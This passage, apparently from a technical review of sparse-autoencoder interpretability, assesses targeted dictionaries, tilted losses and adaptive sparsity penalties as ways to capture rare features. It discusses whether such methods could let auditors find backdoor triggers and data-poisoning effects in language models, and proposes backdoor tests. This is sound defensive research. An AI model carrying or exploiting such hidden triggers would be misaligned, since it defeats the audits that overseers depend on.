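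This is the clearest example of targeted data producing latents for a hazardous subject that a very large dictionary had covered only loosely. Unlike retrieval, synthetic text can supply examples that the corpus lacks. However, the report is a short preliminary note that gives no count of the new latents. Such latents may also reflect the synthetic text more than the model, as some did in the sleeper agent experiments. Claude probably does represent the subject, so the main worry is whether the latents respond equally well to human-written text.

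A related experiment gives some reason for that worry. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on either latents or the model's raw activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. Adding biology text to the dictionary's training data improved the latent-based classifiers on every synthetic test set, but not on the one human-written set.

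The latents did better on a synthetic set translated into other languages and encodings, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.90 for raw activations. On the human-written prompts, raw activations did slightly better than latents from a million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Bricken and colleagues conclude that raw activations are a strong baseline and may be the better choice when accuracy matters most.

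They also trained classifiers on the reconstruction error alone, and these did about as well as the ones trained on latents, so the latents left out plenty of information about the hazard. They didn't investigate why, but they suspect that the sparsity penalty makes latents fire too weakly. If so, the information in the error may be left over from features that do have latents, rather than from features the dictionary missed.

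### Dictionaries for medical text

*Resurrecting the Salmon* goes further than fine-tuning by training dictionaries on medical text alone. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby collected about 195,000 questions and answers (about 50 million tokens) and trained JumpReLU dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models. These explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than general Gemma Scope dictionaries, with about 1% of the training data or less.

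They argue that a narrow subject frees latents for specific features, such as infectious mononucleosis, hair cells in the ear and fractures of the femur. Their examples from a general dictionary are mostly less specific, such as latents for the words "often" and "get". But they chose both sets of examples, so the lists don't show how many specific latents each dictionary has. The reported F1 scores, which reach 1.00 for mononucleosis, are for the latents' written descriptions, so they don't show how reliably the latents fire.

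We would also expect this gain in variance explained from training and testing on similar text, as with the two dictionaries for Qwen. Some of the gain may come from the format, since about 94% of the examples are from a single set of multiple-choice questions for medical entrance exams. Some latents could help just by representing how those questions are written. Testing on clinical notes or textbooks would show how much of the gain comes from the medical content.

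*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that general dictionaries already cover broad medical categories fairly well. The researchers sorted hospital discharge summaries by main diagnosis into 17 groups, such as circulatory and respiratory diseases, and used public dictionaries for 11 Qwen and Gemma models to find the latent that best identified each group. The best latents' average AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.92 across the Qwen models and from 0.70 to 0.90 across the Gemma models. Linear probes scored 0.90 to 0.93 on ten of the 11 models.

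Vaidyanathan and colleagues used broad groups partly because they doubted that latents could distinguish the thousands of individual diagnosis codes. Their results therefore aren't evidence about rare diseases, where a medical dictionary should help most. They do show that a search based on names alone, like the one on Claude 3 Sonnet, could miss latents that respond to a description of a patient. In the Qwen models, only about two or three of the ten best latents for a group also fired on the name of a diagnosis alone.

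Other medical work in 2026 has applied dictionaries to models that don't process ordinary text. *Glyph* (2026) trains a separate dictionary for each type of clinical data, including images, written reports and laboratory results, and combines their latents to search for scientific patterns. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) describes dictionaries for a small model of patients' medical records. In the prediction windows that matter clinically, the model's original activations did as well as the latents or better. The activations reached an AUROC of 0.880 against the latents' 0.871 on one intensive-care dataset, and 0.914 against 0.836 on another. So even a dictionary built for one domain can lose information that a simple classifier would use.

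### Known hazards and unknown triggers

The main objection to targeted dictionaries as a safety tool is that training them requires a seed, so the auditor must already know which hazard to look for. An auditor who knows this can often train a supervised probe instead, which may find the hazard more accurately and with less effort. An auditor who doesn't know the hazard, as with an unknown backdoor trigger, has no seed to start from.

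The evidence for the first part of the objection is fairly strong. Besides the tests on harmful intent, *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large comparisons on known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues ran 113 classification tasks on Gemma 2 9B, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used latents did not outperform those that used the original activations, even when data were scarce or the labels contained errors. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts, and four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected them better than latents did.

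One reason to expect this is that latents are calculated from the activation, so they can't contain information that it lacks, and they usually lose some. Latents could only do better by presenting the information in a more useful form, for example one that leaves out accidental patterns in the training data and so works better on new data. The results on biology prompts in other languages suggest that this happens, but most of the evidence doesn't. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether latents for Gemma 2 can be used to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Probes on the original activations did better within each dataset, and the latents transferred inconsistently to new datasets.

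A dictionary might still work better when the seed is very small. Muhamed and colleagues started from five biographies, which is probably too few to train a reliable probe directly. But an auditor could also train a probe with the retrieved text as examples of the subject and random text as counterexamples. Muhamed and colleagues didn't compare the dictionaries with such a probe, but they did test a simpler supervised method that used 20 keywords about nursing and academic work. It reached 67.7% on the worst group, compared with 76.0% for the general dictionary and 88.5% for the targeted one, although that test didn't include retraining.

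Peng and colleagues accept that latents often do worse on known concepts, but argue that dictionaries are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance. For example, a probe can test whether headlines about protests get more clicks, but someone has to think of protests first. Movva and colleagues trained a dictionary on text embeddings, selected the latents that best predicted how much attention a headline received, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives they tried, including topic models and prompting a language model directly, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful.

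They add that unreliable latents do less harm in this kind of work. A latent that misses half of the protest headlines would make a poor detector, but it can still suggest protests as a hypothesis. Researchers can then label the headlines and test the hypothesis without the latent.

The safety experiments also revealed unexpected flaws in the researchers' data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. Bricken and colleagues found that their classifiers treated instructions about academic formatting as a sign that a prompt was harmless. But simpler methods may sometimes be enough. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by looking at the texts on which a linear probe scored highest.

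The reply is convincing for concepts that the dictionary contains, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing latents. Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer, even if it is familiar. Protests are unknown in this sense, but they appear many times in the headlines. A backdoor trigger can be unknown in a stronger sense, because neither the auditor nor the dictionary's training data has any example of it. Discovery also requires something to explain, such as clicks on a headline, and an auditor who has never seen the backdoor in action has no odd behaviour to explain.

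Targeted data could be more useful when an auditor has seen the bad behaviour but doesn't know what causes it. Suppose a model sometimes writes gibberish, and the auditor has access to its training corpus. The auditor could search the corpus using samples of the gibberish as the seed, which might retrieve the poisoned documents along with their trigger. If the search returned 10 million tokens that included all 250 poisoned documents from the experiment by Souly and colleagues, the trigger would appear about once in 40,000 tokens instead of once in a billion. A dictionary of moderate size might then learn a latent for it.

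At that point, though, the auditor might not need the dictionary, because a string that appears just before the gibberish in 250 documents would be easy to spot by reading them or counting repeated phrases. A dictionary would be more useful if the trigger were a subject or a style instead of a fixed string, since counting phrases would miss it. Either way, the search requires the data that planted the backdoor, which an outside auditor often won't have.

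## Trials of losses that give more weight to rare features

Targeted data makes a rare feature more common, but an auditor needs a seed to find that data. Changing the training loss might avoid this. Under the ordinary loss, feature $i$ counts in proportion to its frequency $p_i$. If each feature's part of the loss had an extra weight of $1/p_i$, the frequencies would cancel and all features would count equally:

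$$\sum_i \frac{1}{p_i}\,p_i L_i = \sum_i L_i$$

Nobody can calculate these weights for a language model, because that would require a list of its features and their frequencies. Researchers instead use measurable substitutes, such as how badly the dictionary reconstructs a token or how often a latent fires. Both are imperfect, because a token can have a high error due to noise and a latent can fire rarely because it has learned nothing useful.

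*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a reweighted loss that does not target rare features. The reason for it is that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without recovering the features behind them. That gap disappears when features are extremely sparse, so the loss seems to matter most for features that are active fairly often.

### The tilted loss

Muhamed and colleagues give more weight to examples with a high loss. They use an existing method called tilted empirical risk minimisation, which replaces the average loss over a batch of $N$ examples with

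$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_t = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{tL_j}\right)$$

Here $L_j$ is the ordinary loss on example $j$, and $t$ is the tilt. As $t$ approaches zero, the formula gives the average loss. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. The reason is clearer from the gradient, in which example $j$ has the weight

$$\frac{e^{tL_j}}{\sum_k e^{tL_k}}$$

Suppose a batch has four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5:

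| Tilt | Tilted loss | Weight on the example with loss 5 |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 2.00 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 2.16 | 33% |
| 1 | 3.67 | 95% |
| 10 | 4.86 | over 99.99% |

Muhamed and colleagues used tilts of 500 and 1 billion. Even at 500, an example whose loss is 0.01 higher than another's gets about 150 times the weight, so training depends almost entirely on the few examples with the highest loss in each batch.

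Tilting could help a rare feature a great deal. It can raise an example's weight from $1/N$ to almost 1, where $N$ is the batch size, so it can multiply the weight by almost $N$. With 4,096 tokens in a batch, a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens could have as much influence on training as one that occurs once in 24,000 tokens would have without tilting.

The rare feature's token gets the full boost, though, only if it has the highest loss in its batch. A token with noise or an unusual mixture of common features can have a higher loss and get the boost instead. If broader latents already reconstruct the rare feature well, as in the blue-square example, its token has a low loss and the tilted loss gives it little weight.

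### Tests of the tilted loss

Muhamed and colleagues first compared the two losses on a language model with 1 million parameters, trained on a collection of simple children's stories called TinyStories. The dictionaries had only 64 latents, with an average of 16 active per token, and the tilt was 1 billion. On TinyStories text, the tilted dictionary had lower and less variable error on rare tokens. Its maximum error was also lower, but its average error was slightly higher.

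The loss should produce this trade-off, but the result doesn't show that the dictionary gained latents for rare features. A dictionary with 64 latents can't have one for every rare word, so at least some of the improvement must come from latents that also activate on other words.

The tilted dictionary's decoder directions were more spread out. Their variation took 40 principal components to describe, compared with 21 for the ordinary dictionary. Muhamed and colleagues interpret this as wider coverage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how varied each latent's examples were, and the tilted dictionary had more very narrow latents, whose examples were similar, and more very broad ones. The researchers think the narrow latents specialise in rare concepts. But the narrow latent they describe fires on the word "an" when a story introduces something new, and that pattern is specific but not rare.

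They then applied the tilted loss to the targeted dictionaries for physics and toxic language, again counting a token as covered if some latent strongly promotes it. With a higher tilt, rare tokens made up a larger share of the covered tokens in physics papers.

This comparison is hard to interpret because the researchers scaled each dictionary's total coverage to 1. A dictionary that covers 5,000 tokens, 1,500 of them rare, would look better than one that covers 10,000 tokens, 2,000 of them rare, even though it covers fewer rare tokens. The result shows that coverage shifted towards rare tokens, but not whether the dictionary covers more of them. On toxic language, tilts of 500 and 1 billion gave the same curve, presumably because a tilt of 500 already focused training on the examples with the highest loss.

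Tilting also made the latents easier to explain. When Claude used its explanations to predict where latents would fire, its F1 scores were higher for the tilted physics dictionary than for the untilted one or the control. Muhamed and colleagues attribute this to broader latents, which are easier to describe. That is plausible, but broader latents are less useful to an auditor who wants to isolate a specific trigger.

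The four sample explanations from the tilted physics dictionary describe zeros in journal citations, mathematical notation, punctuation and commas, all of which are common in physics papers. Four latents are too few to judge the whole dictionary, but they do not support the idea that it specialises in rare concepts.

Muhamed and colleagues also argue mathematically that tilting makes latents more interpretable, because it reduces the bits needed to record which latents are active. Their example has 900 common items and 100 rare ones, and assumes that tilting raises a latent's chance of firing on a common item from 10% to 12% and lowers its chance of firing on a rare item from 50% to 10%. They calculate a saving of about 25 bits per latent.

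This calculation contains an error. Their formula gives 0.060 bits per common item for going from 10% to 12%, about twice the 0.031 they use. With the correct figure, the total rises by about 1 bit per latent instead of falling. The argument could still work with other numbers, but it assumes the improvement on rare items that a theory of tilting would need to explain.

### Costs of tilting

Large tilts can make training numerically unstable. At a tilt of 500, the exponential is too large for a standard 32-bit number once a loss exceeds about 0.18. Subtracting the batch's largest loss before taking exponentials prevents this overflow, but a few examples still determine each update. If a single token dominates every batch, the 1,000 updates used for the physics dictionary depend on only about 1,000 tokens. Muhamed and colleagues also list slower convergence as a drawback.

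The language model predicted text about as well with the tilted physics dictionaries as with the untilted one, but only when L0 was between 85 and 100. Outside that range, the tilted dictionaries' reconstructions were worse. Training at very high or low L0 could also leave many latents inactive, although adjusting the sparsity penalty during training helped.

After tilted training, many latents fired less often on physics papers than the same latents did in the control dictionary. Muhamed and colleagues take this as a sign that the latents now represent rarer concepts, but some might instead have stopped working.

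The tests measured error on rare tokens and examined which words the latents promote. Both are indirect evidence that the latents recovered rare features. No test checked whether latents fire on passages about particular rare concepts, and none involved a backdoor.

### An adaptive penalty for unused latents

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, adjust the sparsity penalty for each latent to reduce the number of dead latents, which they blame mainly on overlap between decoder directions.

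For any fixed set of directions, each activation has a set of latent values that minimises the loss. If two directions are almost the same, a tiny change in the activation can switch the best values from using one latent to using the other. An encoder that computes each latent from a single weighted sum can't reproduce such jumps. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that training then pushes some latents' scores below zero, and they die.

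Their loss adds a second penalty, on the squares of the latent values:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1\sum_i w_i |z_i| + \lambda_2\sum_i z_i^2$$

Suppose two latents have the same direction and must supply a total strength of 2. If their weights $w_i$ are equal, the first penalty is the same whether one latent supplies everything or each supplies 1. The second penalty is $4\lambda_2$ if one latent supplies everything and $2\lambda_2$ if each supplies 1, so sharing lowers the total penalty. The ideal latent values then change gradually with the activation. Chaudhry and colleagues prove that, for fixed weights and directions, these values can change by at most $1/(2\sqrt{2\lambda_2})$ times as much as the activation does, or about 35 times as much at the setting they used for Llama.

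The weights $w_i$ depend on how active each latent has been:

$$w_i = \left(\frac{a_{\text{ref}}}{a_i}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $a_i$ is a running average of the latent's value over all tokens, including those where it is zero, and $a_{\text{ref}}$ is the mean of these averages for the most active 5% of latents. The researchers keep every weight between 0.01 and 10. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a latent whose average is 1% of the reference has a weight of 10, so its penalty is ten times the base penalty whenever it fires.

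The formula therefore penalises latents for rare features more heavily, since a latent that seldom fires has a low average. In discussing their results, Chaudhry and colleagues say the opposite, that the penalty rises for frequently active latents and encourages the others. This description doesn't match the formula or their main proof, which requires the penalty to become negligible for latents that represent real features and to grow without limit for the rest.

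They keep the penalty equal for all latents during the first 4,000 updates, so that useful ones have time to develop. In their test on Pythia-70M, these updates cover about 33 million tokens. A feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens has about a 28% chance of appearing in that time. Its latent would probably get a higher penalty before training had included a single example of the feature.

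### Fewer dead latents, but which features?

The next table compares the adaptive method with TopK dictionaries. The synthetic data had 1,024 features with heavily overlapping directions. The Pythia dictionaries had 4,096 latents, and the Llama 3.1 8B dictionaries had 131,072.

| Data | Approximate L0 | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, adaptive | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, adaptive |
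|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 47% | 51% |
| Pythia-70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68% | 63% |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76% | 72% |
| Pythia-70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 51% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 58% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 66% | 47% |

The synthetic test gives good evidence that overlap between feature directions can cause dead latents even when no feature is rarer than the others. Each activation contained 16 of the 1,024 features, chosen with equal probability, so every feature appeared in about 1.6% of activations. When the directions overlapped little, the same methods left few latents dead.

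The comparison with TopK is less informative about current practice because Chaudhry and colleagues trained TopK without an auxiliary loss for dead latents. They left it out to keep the amount of compute similar and to test their method on its own. The adaptive method might be a useful alternative to that loss, but these results don't show that it keeps more latents alive than the loss does.

At an L0 of about 32 on Llama, the adaptive dictionary had more live latents than TopK but worse reconstruction. It had about 58,000 live latents and explained 20% of the variance, while TopK had about 16,000 and explained 51%.

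Some of the additional latents could be near-copies, because the squared penalty is lower when several latents share one feature. The Pythia results give this some support. At an L0 of about 32, the 90th percentile of the overlap between latents was 0.63 with the adaptive method and 0.33 with TopK. But on Llama the adaptive method had less overlap than TopK, 0.14 against 0.31, so duplication doesn't explain the extra latents there.

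Chaudhry and colleagues measured how evenly the dictionary used its latents. They didn't check whether the newly active latents matched rare features, and they didn't test a backdoor. They acknowledge that many latents in the Llama dictionary may have stayed dead because training was too short to include examples of specialised features.

*C²R* (2026) uses a different penalty to reduce splitting and absorption, which acts more strongly on latents that are often active together. Its results provide a small check on whether such uneven treatment harms rare features. Among latents for the 26 first letters of words in Gemma 2 2B, absorption was slightly more common for frequent letters, with a rank correlation of 0.40, and it stayed below 0.1 for Q, J and X. The weaker penalty therefore did no obvious harm to the rare letters, but even words beginning with X are far more common than a backdoor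 trigger is likely to be.

### Assigning latents different firing frequencies

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Group Bias Adaptation, a method that sets in advance how often different latents should fire. A conference version of the paper (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) expanded the analysis. The dictionary has ten equal groups of latents, with target firing frequencies that fall from 10% of activations to 0.01%. Each target is a little less than half the one before, so common and rare features should both have latents with a suitable frequency.

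The loss contains only the reconstruction error. Gradient descent adjusts the directions and output strengths, while a separate rule adjusts each latent's bias, the constant added to its score. Every 50 updates, the rule is applied using the last 25,600 activations. It lowers the bias of any latent that fired more often than its target and raises the bias of any that hardly fired. Other biases stay the same, so the target is an upper limit and a latent can settle below it.

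Chen and colleagues based this on tests with known features. They found that a latent reliably learns a feature when it fires somewhat more often than the feature occurs, but not too much more. If the feature's frequency is $f$, the latent's frequency is $p$ and the activation has $d$ dimensions, their theory gives the range

$$f \lesssim p \lesssim \min\{\sqrt{f},\, df\}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. With 2,000 dimensions, a feature that occurs on 1 activation in 10,000 could have a latent that fires on anywhere from 0.01% to 1% of activations. Several of the ten groups fall in this range.

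The default groups' targets are probably too high for a trigger. For a feature that occurs once in 100 million activations, the upper end of the range is about 1 in 50,000, while the lowest target is 1 in 10,000. This comparison is rough because the logarithmic factors could be large and a latent can fire less often than its target. Adding groups with lower targets would be easy, but the rule would also need to measure each latent's firing rate over a longer window. A latent that correctly fires once in a million activations would be silent in about 97% of the 25,600-activation windows, and after each silent window the rule would push it to fire more often.

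### The recovery guarantee and its tests

Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the algorithm can recover every feature, and they believe it is the first such guarantee for a method of training sparse dictionaries. The proof assumes that each activation is exactly a sum of a few fixed directions with nonnegative strengths. It also requires a dictionary wide enough that some latents start in a favourable position. Both conditions probably fail for dictionaries of real language models.

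The synthetic tests also relied on wide dictionaries, with four latents for every feature. One used 512 latents for 128 features, and the other about 262,000 for 65,536. In the larger test, each feature occurred on about 1 activation in 22,000. Recovery worked only when the latents' frequency closely matched that of the features, as the theory predicts for features packed tightly into few dimensions.

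These tests did measure recovery, by counting the features that had a latent with a sufficiently similar direction. But all features within a test were equally common, so rare features never competed with common ones for latents.

On real models, Chen and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 66,000 latents on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using code and Wikipedia text, and also tested Gemma 2 2B. The method reconstructed activations about as well as TopK at the same sparsity and kept 99% of latents alive. Separate training runs with the method also learned more similar directions than separate TopK runs did. In the earlier version, they found that dictionaries trained with the standard sparsity penalty were also consistent between runs, but reconstructed activations less well.

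Those properties are useful, and the low share of dead latents is impressive without an auxiliary loss. But they are weak evidence that a dictionary captures rare features, because a latent in the 0.01% group could represent part of a common feature, and separate runs can agree while missing the same features. The reported results don't include a count of rare concepts that have a latent, or a backdoor test.

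SynthSAEBench would be a good next test, since its features differ in frequency and all but the most common fall within the range of the ten groups. It would also allow a comparison with BeFOND, which rescales updates instead of changing the loss. Vafaii and colleagues report that BeFOND recovered known rare features.

### How these methods could be tested on a backdoor

The Gaperon triggers would allow a direct test of the tilted loss. A trigger occurs about once in 5 million tokens of the ordinary dictionary data, so with batches of 4,096 tokens, about one batch in 1,200 would contain one. Tilting could multiply the trigger's weight in that batch by up to 4,096. If the trigger changes the activation as much as the layer 15 results suggest, its token might well have the highest loss until the dictionary learns to reconstruct it.

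Researchers could train otherwise identical dictionaries with and without the tilt and compare how often each kind has a latent that detects the trigger. They could run the same comparison for Group Bias Adaptation by adding groups with lower target frequencies.

The trigger-free dataset would be a useful control, because neither method should help there. The tilted loss can only increase the weight of examples in a batch, and a latent with a very low target frequency still has to learn its direction from the data.
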